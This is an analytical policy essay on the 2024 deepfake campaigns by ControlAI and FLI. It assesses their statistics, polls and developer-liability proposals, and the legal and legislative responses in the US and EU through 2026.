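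ControlAI presented this as a 3,000% rise in "deepfake fraud", but Onfido was counting attempts that it had detected. The figure doesn't show how many attempts succeeded or how much money anyone lost, and it doesn't cover voice-cloning scams, such as a fake grandchild asking for bail money. The rise also started from a very low base. *Identity in the Age of Deepfakes: Why This Isn't the Fraud Apocalypse* (Koch, 2025), written for Entrust, which had since bought Onfido, says Onfido saw its first deepfake attempt only in 2021. Even in 2023, more than 80% of attacks on Onfido's face checks consisted of pointing the camera at a video playing on a screen.

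Sumsub, a competitor, saw a smaller but still steep rise, detecting ten times as many deepfakes worldwide in 2023 as in 2022, according to ASIS International's *Cryptocurrency Industry is Targeted Most in Deepfake Frauds* (2024). The number quadrupled the next year, when deepfakes made up 7% of the identity fraud attempts Sumsub recorded, compared with 50% for forged documents, according to Carrier Management (2024). Both companies sell protection against deepfakes and gain from alarming figures. They agree that attempts multiplied, but the evidence supports little more than that. Critch's letter was a little more careful than ControlAI or FLI, with its statement that fraud had "reportedly" increased.

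### The polls

The British figure of 86% comes from the October 2023 poll, for which YouGov questioned 2,086 adults online and weighted the answers to represent the population. ControlAI's *Poll Results* describes the measure as a ban on "non-consensual deepfakes" and reports that 5% opposed it. The January campaign text changed this to 86% support for "a deepfake ban". ControlAI could answer that it defines deepfakes as non-consensual, but most readers don't, and "non-consensual" brings sexual images to mind. The result is good evidence that Britons want to protect people from such images, but we can infer little from it about whether they would ban a misleading video of a politician.

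A second YouGov survey for ControlAI found 82% support in Spain, 77% in France and 74% in Italy. The published sample list also includes 1,136 Germans, but ControlAI gave no German result.

FLI's American figure of 77% is older and comes from a different question. Pew Research Center conducted the survey between 19 February and 4 March 2019, when few people could make a convincing deepfake at home. Pew asked people which mattered more, taking steps to limit altered videos and images meant to deceive, or protecting the freedom to publish and see them. Respondents favored restrictions by 77% to 22%, with no difference between Republicans and Democrats. FLI presented this as support for "regulations to restrict the creation and use of deepfakes". But Pew's question also covered media altered without AI, and it didn't specify who should take the steps, so a respondent who wanted Facebook to delete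 misleading clips would have chosen the same answer as one who wanted a law against the software.

Later polls suggest that support depends heavily on the wording:

| Poll | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, US, September 2024 | Ban on knowingly sharing deceptive AI content about an election in the months around it | No answer above 57% |
| University of Maryland, US, 2024 | Ban on deepfakes in political campaigns | 84% in favour |
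| YouGov, Britain, January 2025 | Criminal offence of creating sexually explicit deepfakes without consent | 71% for the most common answer |
| YouGov, Britain, January 2026 | Ban on AI companies supplying tools designed to create intimate images without consent | 64% for the most common answer |

Two American polls from the same year differ by at least 27 percentage points. YouGov's *Would you support or oppose banning people or groups from knowingly sharing* (2024) asked about people who share fakes, which may have raised worries about free speech. The University of Maryland asked about political campaigns, for which voters may have less sympathy. The two British questions, YouGov's *Would you support or oppose making it a criminal offence to create* (2025) and *Would you support or oppose making it illegal for AI companies* (2026), offered five answers, and the most common was presumably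 strong support. If so, the British public is nearly as willing to act against the companies that supply deepfake tools as against the people who use them. That would have pleased Leahy, although a tool "designed to" undress people is an easier target than a general image generator that someone misuses.

### How much of the case was about elections

The campaign documents give elections a minor part, as this comparison shows.

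| Document | What it contains on elections | What it contains on catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, poll release, October 2023 | Nothing | Questions about banning superintelligence |
| Leahy in TIME, January 2024 | Nothing | The reason for the whole strategy |
| ControlAI, campaign text, January 2024 | One sentence | Nothing |
| ControlAI, *Campaign Statement* | "Undermine democracy", third of three harms | Nothing |
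| Open letter, February 2024 | One of eight reasons | Opening line on "significant harm to humanity" |
| Stewart's motion, February 2024 | Third of three harms | Nothing |
| FLI, campaign page | Half a sentence, and a quotation about democracy | A link to an article on "global catastrophe" |
| FLI, press release, August 2024 | Nothing | A note to editors about the pause letter |

The open letter's paragraph on pornography runs to nearly 100 words and gives five statistics. Its paragraph on elections has fewer than 40 words and only one figure, that half the world's population would soon face an election. None of the letter's three demands mentions politics. The duty that ControlAI wanted to place on developers named sexual material and fraudulent content but not politics, so a company could have complied in full while its model went on producing fake speeches by candidates. Miotti and Wasil's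 policy paper also lists manipulation of voters third, after sexual abuse and fraud.

Elections were probably not central to the campaigners' case, since FLI didn't mention them in a press release three months before the American presidential vote. But the 2024 elections did give campaigners a deadline, which they lacked for deepfake sexual abuse, a problem that had gone on for years without much legislation.

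Articles about the campaign put more weight on elections than the campaigners did. The Decoder's *AI researchers' open letter demands action on deepfakes before they destroy democracy* based its headline on one of the letter's eight reasons, though the signatories had written only of "a growing threat to democratic processes". Holyrood's *Deepfakes are a growing threat to our democracy and our privacy*, an opinion piece in a Scottish political magazine, promoted ControlAI's campaign by citing the Biden robocall and a fake clip in which Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, seemed to want to delay Remembrance Sunday. Someone who followed the campaign only through such articles could easily have remembered it as a prediction about elections.

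### How openly the campaigners mentioned catastrophic risk

Leahy was the most open, and ControlAI was nearly as direct when it wrote about its polls. *Poll Results* claimed that AI company executives admit the technology has the potential "to collapse civilization, or even to kill us all". It then argued that government regulation of the most advanced AI would greatly reduce this risk and, as a secondary benefit, make deepfakes harder to produce.

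ControlAI left all of this out of the documents it wrote for politicians. An MP who read only the *Campaign Statement* would have learned that most AI-generated media is "beneficial and innocuous" and that deepfakes are the exception. ControlAI's other views were public, in newspapers from the previous October and elsewhere on its website, but the statement gave MPs no reason to look for them.

FLI linked deepfakes to catastrophe in a different way. On 30 April 2024, The Hill published an article by Hamza Chaudhry, one of FLI's US policy specialists, headlined "Humanity is one convincing deepfake away from a global catastrophe". FLI says the article is about how deepfakes can destabilise democracy and national security. The danger in the headline is a forgery that sets off a disaster among people, not AI escaping human control. The headline is more alarming than anything the campaigners wrote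 about elections. An editor may have written it, but FLI displayed it on its campaign page.

Some safety advocates later questioned whether the campaign had been sincere. Leahy, at least, had publicly described the plan before FLI's coalition existed and before anyone had signed Critch's letter.

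## The argument that developers should answer for deepfakes

Miotti and Wasil made a detailed case for developer obligations in February 2024. They argued that a few companies build the models behind deepfakes, that billions of people could use those models, and that nobody can take back software once people have downloaded it. If they are right, the law can't just punish the people who make deepfakes. It would also have to place duties on companies that build the models, offer them to the public or rent out the computing power to run them.

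### Few developers, billions of possible users

Miotti and Wasil counted only a handful of developers able to build a powerful generator. They named OpenAI, Google, Stability AI and Midjourney, along with two projects aimed specifically at deepfakes, DeepFaceLab and FaceSwap.

Later research on video generators supports this premise. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared ten popular families of open-weight video models by counting search results on sites where people share AI videos and modified models. Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 94% of the sexual videos they counted on Civitai, a large model-sharing site, and 91% of the other videos. Open-weight video in general therefore depended on very few developers. The researchers did not count election fakes.

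However, many people modify models after a developer releases them. Civitai reported that in 2024 people used its site to train 446,000 adapters, small add-on files that can teach an existing model a new face, style or subject. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns that such modifications can increase risk and predicts more harm as more people make them. Miotti and Wasil mention "tweaked" models only briefly. A duty on the few original developers works only if the many people who modify their models can't easily undo the developers' safeguards.

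The claim about billions of users refers to how many people could make a deepfake, since some apps need no programming and take less than 30 seconds. This matters for enforcement because a law against making deepfakes does little for a victim who can't identify the maker. In October 2023, more than 30 girls at a New Jersey high school learned that male classmates had made sexual deepfakes of them, and reports suggested that the victims did not know which boys were responsible.

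Miotti and Wasil contrast OpenAI's image generator with DeepFaceLab to show why some software is hard to recall. OpenAI runs its model on its own servers, so it can log requests, block some of them, fix flaws and suspend accounts. DeepFaceLab's users run the program on their own computers, where its makers can do none of this. Civitai's experience in 2025 suggests that recall is as hard as Miotti and Wasil feared. Under pressure from new regulations and payment processors, Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. Users saved more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to another site, Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite requests to remove them. This is also a problem for Miotti and Wasil's remedy, since a new duty on developers can't affect the models that people already have.

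### The duty proposed for each actor

| Actor | Proposed duty | Precedent that Miotti and Wasil cite |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Take reasonable steps to stop their models from making deepfakes, show that users can't easily bypass these steps, and keep illegal material out of the training data | GPS chips that stop working above certain speeds, so that nobody can use them in weapons |
| Companies that offer models to users | Verify accounts, detect attempts to make deepfakes, and cut off the people responsible | Banks' checks on customers to prevent money laundering |
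| Compute providers | Check who their customers are, monitor what they do, and cut off those who make deepfakes | The same checks by banks |
| People who make or spread deepfakes | Face criminal penalties and lawsuits | Laws against child sexual abuse material |

The companies would be liable for negligence, so a court would ask only whether they had taken reasonable steps, not whether they had intended anyone to make deepfakes. Miotti and Wasil saw a weakness in a bill then before the British Parliament, because prosecutors might have to prove intent. The bill covered people who made equipment intending to enable others to create intimate images. A company could escape liability by claiming it meant to help people edit pictures with everyone's consent, even if most of its users were doing something else.

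The duty about training data responds to events in December 2023, when researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a huge image collection that Stability AI had used to train Stable Diffusion. The organisation behind the collection withdrew it voluntarily, and Miotti and Wasil wanted the law to require such withdrawals.

Stable Diffusion also provides good evidence that a developer's choices affect abuse. Stability AI filtered adult content out of the training images for version 2. When Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for sexual images made with each version, they found 128 results for version 2, more than 179,000 for version 1 and at least 300,000 for a later model, SDXL. Users had complained about version 2, and the researchers think Stability AI went back to training on sexual images afterwards. They caution that changes in the models' design or in users' tastes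 may explain some of the difference. Version 1 also remained available, so although filtering made version 2 less useful for making sexual images, it may not have reduced the total number of sexual deepfakes.

Filtering training data would do much less to prevent election deepfakes. A developer can remove nudity from the training images and still have a good general-purpose generator, but a fake speech by a president contains the same elements as any other speech. Removing the president's face wouldn't help much either, because DreamBooth, a technique published in 2022, can teach an image model to depict a particular person from three to five photographs.

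The most far-reaching duty concerns access. Miotti and Wasil list several measures that a company "could" take, including offering a model only through an application programming interface (API), an online connection to a model that stays on the company's servers. But when they describe the results of their policy, they write that "malicious users would only be able to access deepfake technology through APIs". This could be true only if developers stopped releasing capable generators as open-weight models, so their proposal amounts to a ban on such releases.

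### The Biden robocall under these rules

Miotti and Wasil used the fake Biden call in New Hampshire to illustrate their proposal. They wrote that under existing law the call's maker might face prosecution, but the companies whose services the maker had used would not have to change anything. Under their proposal, the maker would be clearly liable, and so would any company that had failed to monitor or verify its users. They were writing within weeks of the call, before the facts about it were public, and those facts make it a hard case for their proposal.

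ElevenLabs, whose software produced the voice, had built the model and offered it to the public. Customers used the software through its website and had to pay by credit card to clone a voice, so the company already supervised access. Under its impersonation policy, which Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024) reported for Bloomberg, the company said it would remove voices cloned without permission but allowed clones of politicians in obvious parodies. Five of its 40 employees worked on moderation. These measures did not stop the recording, and ElevenLabs suspended the account only after outside researchers had traced the audio.

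To prevent the call, ElevenLabs would have needed to ask for proof of Biden's consent or refuse to clone the voices of well-known politicians. A filter for suspicious text would probably have failed, because a request to save one's vote for November sounds like ordinary campaigning. Refusing politicians' voices would have worked better, but it would also have blocked the satire that Miotti and Wasil wanted to protect. They don't say whether a company with ElevenLabs' precautions would count as negligent.

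Paul Carpenter, the magician who made the audio for the consultant Steve Kramer, would have been liable under a rule that punishes creation. He told reporters that he hadn't known how Kramer would distribute it, according to the Washington Examiner, but that might not have helped him.

A check by a compute provider would have been useless, because a $1 job would not have stood out and any cloud company involved would have had ElevenLabs, not Carpenter, as its customer.

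The companies that delivered the call had a better chance to stop it, but Miotti and Wasil left telephone services out of their supply chain. According to the FCC, the calling firm, Voice Broadcasting, received the finished recording from Kramer and added a sentence to the end with a number for people who wanted no more calls. Lingo Telecom then put calls onto the telephone network.

Lingo had a legal duty to check its customers. American carriers must attach a digital rating to each call showing how much they trust the caller ID. When the FCC announced the case, it said Lingo had given these calls the highest rating without trying to verify the number. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) proposed a $2 million fine for this failure to use reasonable "Know Your Customer" procedures. Lingo later settled with the FCC and agreed to adopt a compliance plan.

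Nathan Simington, an FCC commissioner, pointed out that the agency had never specified what a proper check involved. In a letter quoted by CyberScoop, he wrote that "Lingo probably complied with industry standards" and urged the FCC to set specific rules. His objection applies at least as strongly to Miotti and Wasil's "reasonable steps", because telephone companies have far more settled practices than AI developers do.

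### The same duties against a larger risk

Four months before the deepfakes paper, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) proposed policies to prevent human extinction from advanced AI. Both papers started from the premise that only a few companies could build the most powerful systems and that the hardware they needed was expensive and concentrated in a few places, which gave governments a bottleneck at which to intervene.

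| Duty | Against deepfakes | Against catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of safeguards | Developers show that users can't easily bypass them | Developers show that the risk is acceptably low before they build a system |
| Limits on open release | Companies offer models through a service they can shut off | Governments can order a company to withdraw a model in an emergency |
| Compute checks | Providers verify customers and cut off those who make deepfakes | Regulators monitor large data centres and can halt training |
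| Clean training data | No illegal material | None |
| Penalties for individual users | Criminal and civil | None |
| Cap on computing power | None | A ban on training above 10²⁴ operations outside one international institution |

*Taking control* does not explicitly ban open-weight models. But an order to withdraw a model would be pointless if thousands of people had already downloaded it, so both proposals depend on companies keeping powerful models on their own servers. The standards of proof are also alike. Miotti suggested that a developer might have to show, for example, that it could stop a model from ever producing certain content, or that bypassing the model's safeguards would cost more than $100,000. A deepfake law could use either test almost unchanged.

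This overlap made deepfakes useful as an entry point. A country that adopted the deepfake proposal would have cloud companies that knew their customers, developers used to defending their safeguards in court, and few new open-weight generators. Politicians could vote for all of it without having an opinion on whether AI could cause human extinction. Extending the rules to more dangerous systems would then be much easier than starting from nothing.

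The compute checks are the clearest sign that Miotti and Wasil had the larger risk in mind. The checks make little sense against deepfakes, which many people can generate on their own computers, but much more against advanced AI, which companies train in a few enormous data centres. One source they cite for the checks is a paper about overseeing frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. In their conclusion they refer readers to *Taking control* and to a proposed treaty on computing power, and say that deepfake policy could help establish "guardrails and processes that can protect society from ever-evolving threats from AI". A careful reader could therefore see the connection, though Miotti and Wasil do not mention extinction in the text.

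The two sets of duties differ most in their timing. A negligence claim comes after someone has suffered harm, while Miotti wanted companies to prove safety before they trained a dangerous system. A deepfake law would therefore have established that developers are responsible for harm, but not that they need permission to train a system. Miotti also admitted that AI experts did not know how to show that a very advanced system was safe, so a duty to prove safety would work as a ban until someone could.

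### Whether courts could impose the duty without a new law

Legal scholars have since reached a similar conclusion based on existing law. *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) argues that American courts could hold AI companies responsible under product liability law. Victims can rarely identify the person who made a deepfake, and that person may be a teenager with no money or an operator in another country. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, which leaves the companies that build the generators. Miotti and Wasil had proposed developer liability two years earlier, as had the open letter on deepfakes, although the article presents it as an option that scholars and policymakers had overlooked. The article's new contribution is the claim that courts could act without new legislation.

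Under the test the article uses, a product has a design defect if it lacks a safety measure that would have been worth its cost. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues would call an image generator defective if anyone could use it to make sexual deepfakes of real people instantly, anonymously and untraceably. To avoid liability, a company could record who made each such image and stop users from making one from an uploaded photograph. A company with reasonable safeguards would not be liable even if someone still managed to harm a victim. This approach is more specific than Miotti and Wasil's proposal and more generous to companies, and it would give them much of the certainty that Simington thought Lingo had lacked.

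Plaintiffs would still face several difficulties. Under a standard American legal definition, a product is tangible property, which software is not, although a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product in 2025. A company could also argue that the user caused the harm. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues reply that someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground is responsible even if a child pulls the trigger. Courts are also reluctant to compensate emotional harm without a physical injury, and the harm from a sexual deepfake is mostly emotional. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues answer that misusing a woman's image injures her specifically, so recognising that injury would not let everyone upset by the picture sue.

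Election deepfakes fit this theory badly. A manufacturer owes a duty of care to people whom its product could foreseeably injure, and harm to democracy doesn't fall on any one person. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues therefore expect courts to find no such duty for political deepfakes. This may be too pessimistic for cases like the robocall, where three voters sued Kramer and won, though they relied on voting and telephone laws, not product liability. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues hope that safeguards against sexual deepfakes will also help with political ones. Tracing might help if companies applied it to every image of a real person, but a rule against uploading photographs to make sexual images would not prevent fake speeches.

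### Free speech

US law protects political speech most strongly, so a duty to prevent political deepfakes is more vulnerable in court than a duty to prevent sexual ones. Miotti and Wasil reply that the First Amendment already has limits. Copyright law restricts copying but permits fair use, and defamation law lets people sue over damaging lies. A deepfake law could similarly exempt satire and commentary.

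The defamation cases cited to support developer liability don't help the argument much. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court ruled that public officials can win a defamation suit only if the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), it protected a crude parody of a public figure. Both decisions made it harder to sue over false or offensive statements about public officials and public figures. Negligence is much easier to prove than what *Sullivan* requires, so a law that made developers liable for negligently enabling lies about politicians would invite a challenge.

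Supporters could answer that a duty to design software safely regulates a product and affects speech only incidentally. Courts are more lenient with such laws, and Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues cite scholarship reporting that judges repeatedly upheld heavy penalties on software developers under this approach. The argument is strongest for neutral measures such as keeping records of users. It is weaker for a duty to block fake videos of candidates, because a company would have to judge a video's content and whether viewers would believe it.

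### Open-weight models and people who remove the safeguards

Another objection is that rules for responsible companies achieve little when anyone can use a careless company's model instead. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reply that obstacles reduce abuse even when determined people can get past them. According to one study they cite, legal sales of films and other content rose by 11% to 14% when search engines removed links to pirated copies, though the copies remained online. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little skill, so a small obstacle may stop them.

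This reply is less convincing for elections. Kramer was an experienced political consultant who paid someone else to do the technical work, and a foreign intelligence service can afford better help. Obstacles should still discourage people who make political fakes casually, but they offer less protection against the planned deception that worried most people in 2024.

Developers also have no clear way to show that the safeguards on an open-weight model are hard to bypass. Users could disable Stable Diffusion's original filter with a small change to the code. Researchers have tried removing a model's knowledge of sexual content, but further training can often restore it. One recent method resisted 2,500 steps of such training, which is encouraging but far from permanent protection. Kamachee and colleagues studied ten video model families and found no sign in the developers' reports that any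 had been tested against this kind of attack.

The sources disagree about what the law should do. Miotti and Wasil would in effect require developers to keep control of their models. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues suggest that a developer could meet its duty by releasing a model under a licence that forbids removing the safeguards. Kamachee and colleagues call such terms effectively unenforceable once people have the model. But they don't want to ban open-weight models, because these help outside researchers study safety and prevent a few companies from holding all the power. They favour filtering, testing and gradual release, though they warn that gradual release could burden small developers and academics more than large companies.

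Keeping a model on a company's servers does not by itself prevent misuse. In the winter of 2025–26, users of Grok, the AI system on Elon Musk's platform X, produced up to 7,751 sexualized images an hour. Musk's company could have blocked these images because it controlled the model. The case is a stronger argument for a legal duty to supervise users than for keeping models closed.

### Tracing and watermarking

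A victim who wants to sue a developer must first show which model produced the fake. The robocall shows that this is possible but difficult. Reporters ran a recording of the call through ElevenLabs' detection tool, which gave a 2% chance that ElevenLabs' software or any other AI had made it. Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, then removed the background noise, cut the audio into 155 short segments and compared them with samples from more than 100 speech generators. It concluded that the voice almost certainly came from ElevenLabs. ElevenLabs' tool reported an 84% match on Pindrop's cleaned-up version.

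Investigators had an advantage here because the call came from a popular commercial service whose output Pindrop already had on file. A privately modified open-weight model would be harder to recognise, and its developer could argue that someone else's changes had caused the harm. Identifying the model also doesn't prove that its developer was negligent. To make tracing easier, Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues propose requiring companies to connect each sexual deepfake to the account that created it. Synthesia, which makes AI video presenters, already keeps a record of every video and adds a watermark with information about its origin.

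A watermark here is a signal hidden in a file that software can detect. Requiring one would be cheaper than most of the duties that Miotti and Wasil propose, and it would leave people free to make what they like. The two reject watermarks as a substitute because a sexual deepfake humiliates its victim even when everyone knows it is fake, and because researchers at Harvard have shown that a determined attacker can remove any watermark.

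Their point about humiliation doesn't apply as well to elections, where most of the harm comes from people believing the fake. A reliable label on a false video of a candidate would prevent much of that harm, so watermarking suits election deepfakes better than sexual ones. But voters must be able to notice the label, and nobody who answered Kramer's call could have checked the audio for a hidden signal.

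Miotti and Wasil are right that watermarks can be removed, but the same objection applies equally to the safeguards they want developers to build. They fault watermarks for failing against a determined adversary, yet ask only that the safeguards not be easy to bypass. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues are more consistent. They accept that skilled users will defeat both, and argue that a little extra effort and the risk of being identified would deter most other users.

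## Which duties lawmakers and companies accepted

Between 2024 and 2026, many lawmakers agreed that election deepfakes were a problem, but they rarely made AI developers responsible for them. American states put most of the duties on the people who pay for political ads. California also tried to make platforms remove deepfakes, but a federal judge blocked the requirement. Developers mostly had to label what their models produced, though the EU set stricter rules for sexual images.

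| Measure | Who bears the duty | What they must do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state election laws | Usually whoever pays for the ad | Label deepfakes or, in a few states, not use them | 29 states had laws in effect in August 2026 |
| California AB 2839 | Anyone who distributes election deepfakes | Stop distributing them, and label satire | A judge struck it down in August 2025 |
| California AB 2655 | Large platforms | Remove deepfakes that users report | A judge barred enforcement against X and Rumble |
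| California AB 2355 | Political committees | Label ads made with AI | Neither ruling affected it |
| California AI Transparency Act | Developers of popular generators | Add hidden labels and offer a free detection tool | Took effect in August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | Developers of the largest models | Take precautions against catastrophe | The governor vetoed it |
| US Take It Down Act | People who post intimate images, and platforms | Not post them without consent; remove them on request | Fully in effect since May 2026 |
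| EU AI Act, labelling rules | Developers, and people who publish deepfakes | Mark AI output; disclose deepfakes | Apply from August 2026 |
| EU "nudification" ban | Suppliers of the apps | Keep them off the market | Applies from 2 December 2026 |
| Munich accord | 20 technology companies | Take voluntary precautions | No penalties |

### State election laws

By August 2026, 29 states had election-deepfake laws in effect, and courts had permanently blocked the laws of two more, California and Hawaii. These figures, from the National Conference of State Legislatures, appear in Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). Only five states had such a law before 2024, and 20 more had joined them by the time Montana acted in May 2025, according to *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* by Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for these laws. The earliest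 on the group's *Tracker* is a Texas law from June 2019, more than four years before ControlAI took up deepfakes.

Most states allow a deepfake in a political ad as long as it has a label. Axios lists Maryland, Minnesota and Texas as banning them outright, and MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* adds Oregon. Minnesota bans circulating an unauthorised deepfake of a candidate to injure the candidate or influence the election, and a label is no defence, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. Many of the laws apply only near an election, typically for the last 90 days, though Texas's ban covers the last 30 and Maryland's applies all year.

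In most states, a candidate who appears in a deepfake can sue whoever paid for or sponsored the ad, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley Rein. Penalties range from small fines to prison. The laws typically exempt platforms and news organisations, and none of the types of law in the guide puts a duty on the company that built the model. Colorado comes closest by requiring the ad's metadata to name the AI tool, but the sponsor must supply it. If someone repeated the Biden robocall, laws like these would make the consultant liable but not the voice-cloning company.

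Such laws work best against identifiable people who care about staying legal, such as candidates and their consultants. They can do little about an anonymous account or a foreign intelligence service. There is little evidence yet that they deter even campaigns. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes these laws, argued before the midterms that most were too new for their deterrent effect to be measured, and noted that few states' labelling rules had faced a court challenge.

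### California in September 2024

California is a good place to compare deepfake bills with broader AI safety bills, because the legislature sent both kinds to the same governor in the same session. Gavin Newsom signed three deepfake bills, AB 2655, AB 2839 and AB 2355, on 17 September 2024. On 29 September he vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of frontier AI.

California's election bills came mainly from people who worked on democracy, while AI safety advocates put their effort in the state into SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic AI risk. Marc Berman and Gail Pellerin, both Democrats in the state assembly, wrote the election bills, AB 2655 and AB 2839. The bills' main outside sponsor was the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, a project of the good-government group California Common Cause. Senator Scott Wiener, also a Democrat, wrote SB 1047.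 Its sponsors included the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 statement on extinction, and Encode Justice, the student group in FLI's deepfakes coalition.

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sued companies that did not comply. These requirements were much closer to the duties in Miotti's *Taking control* than anything in the election bills was.

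Newsom signed the election bills to address a visible harm. That summer, Elon Musk had reposted a video by Christopher Kohls that used an AI version of Kamala Harris's voice to mock her presidential campaign. Newsom replied that manipulating a voice like this "should be illegal", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*.

In his veto message on SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and size, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He thought this could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller models might prove just as dangerous. OpenAI, Google and Meta had also opposed the bill, but they had much less reason to oppose a rule about who must label a campaign ad.

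Newsom fairly consistently preferred rules about particular uses of AI to rules about building models. Leahy had hoped deepfakes would break down this distinction. But California lawmakers could act against election deepfakes without making developers responsible for them, so the three laws gave SB 1047's supporters no precedent.

The deepfake laws may have made Newsom's veto of SB 1047 easier to defend. When his office announced the veto, it noted that he had signed 17 bills on generative AI in the previous 30 days, including those on deepfakes. Nobody can show that he would have signed SB 1047 without the deepfake laws, and the companies' opposition is a simpler explanation for the veto.

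### What the courts did to the California laws

Kohls sued over AB 2839 and AB 2655 in September 2024, and Judge John Mendez suspended most of AB 2839 within weeks, before the presidential election. The satirical website The Babylon Bee, X and the video platform Rumble also sued.

In August 2025, Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down the state's AB 2839 in *Kohls v. Bonta*. Starting 120 days before an election, the law prohibited realistic fakes that were likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, or to undermine confidence in the result. Anyone who received such a fake could sue, even over a repost. Mendez accepted that deepfakes endanger elections and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them, and he cited the Biden robocall as one of the state's examples. But a law that restricts political speech because of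 its content must also use the least restrictive means available, and he found that this one did not. The law also treated viewpoints differently, since a deepfake that flattered a candidate was legal.

Mendez suggested narrower laws. California could prohibit false statements about when, where and how to vote, or speech that actually interferes with voting, and it could allow only harmed candidates to sue. Such a law might still cover something like the robocall, but it would not cover most fake speeches and scandals. He also thought California had not shown why fact-checking would fail, and cited evidence that X's Community Notes and its chatbot Grok were already correcting falsehoods on a large scale.

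AB 2655 failed for a different reason. It would have required large platforms to take users' reports of political deepfakes and then remove the deepfakes, according to MediaPost's *California To Court*. In its *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), the court found that this conflicted with Section 230, the platforms' federal liability shield, so Mendez did not need to decide whether the law also violated free speech. California appealed in September 2025, and both sides filed their main briefs in January and March 2026, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case page from Kohls's lawyers.

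Neither ruling settles whether a state could put a duty on developers. Section 230 gives less protection to a company whose own model created the fake, but the free-speech problem would remain if a state required the company to block certain political content. AB 2355, which requires political committees to label their AI ads, is the most modest of the three laws and has lasted best, since it was not part of either ruling.

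### Congress

In its May 2024 review of deepfake bills, FLI asked Congress to address developers' lack of accountability, which its *Combatting Deepfakes* calls "the core cause of the problem". The leading election bills at the time did not do this. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would have banned people from distributing deceptive AI media about federal candidates, and the AI Transparency in Elections Act would have required labels on political ads. A Senate committee approved both that month, but neither became law.

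Two politicians adopted FLI's position in speeches to the House of Representatives. *US House of Representatives call for legal liability on Deepfakes* (Cumming, 2024), an FLI press release, reports that Jake LaTurner, a Republican, and Joe Morelle, a Democrat, said developers should be liable. LaTurner mentioned elections specifically. The press release also cites polling in which 66% of respondents wanted ElevenLabs held liable for the Biden robocall and 14% did not. This result is closer to the campaign's demand than the Pew figure FLI had used earlier. Neither the speeches nor the support in the poll led to a vote.

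Congress still had no rule on election deepfakes in August 2026, according to Axios. House Democrats planned to propose one in 2027 if they regained power, and they won the House in November. The Trump administration and some Republicans in Congress were trying to override state AI laws, according to Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*. Depending on its wording, a federal law overriding state laws could remove the states' rules for campaigns and any duties they had placed on developers.

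### Labels as a duty on developers

California did put one relevant duty on developers through the AI Transparency Act, which Newsom signed two days after the election bills and which got less attention. It applies to companies that make image, video or audio generators with more than a million monthly users. They must embed hidden information about a file's origin in what their tools produce, and offer the public a free tool to detect it. They must also give users the option of adding a visible label. Since losing in court over the election laws, California has continued with this more general approach. Because it isn't limited to election content, it's less vulnerable to the objections that defeated AB 2839.

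The EU's AI Act sets two labelling duties. Companies that provide a generator must mark its output in a way that software can detect. People and organisations that use AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, with a lighter duty for obvious satire and art. These rules apply from August 2026, with some extra time for generators already on the market. The European Commission's first draft in 2021 already required people to disclose deepfakes, and EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, so the campaigns of 2024 did not bring about the rule.

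Miotti and Wasil had rejected watermarks as a substitute for stopping a model from making deepfakes, so labelling gave them much less than they wanted. A labelling duty does establish that a government can tell a developer how to build a generator, but it doesn't require the company to check what its customers are doing or refuse any request.

California's law requires companies to add the labels, but most chatbots don't look for them, as *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reported two months after the rules took effect. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a picture is real may therefore get the wrong answer even though the label is in the file. Companies can also use different kinds of labels, so one company's detector may not recognise another company's labels.

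### Why rules for sexual images went further

State lawmakers legislated more on sexual deepfakes than on political ones. In January 2026, 46 states had laws on sexual deepfakes and 28 had laws on political ones, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States*. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) counted 42 new state laws on sexual deepfakes and eight on political communications by 10 July of that year.

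Congress's first deepfakes law was also about sexual images. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The platforms' duty began in May 2026, and Axios reported that advocates were already complaining of inconsistent removal. A similar federal duty to remove political deepfakes would face far more serious free-speech objections, because someone would have to decide quickly which posts about a candidate were deceptive.

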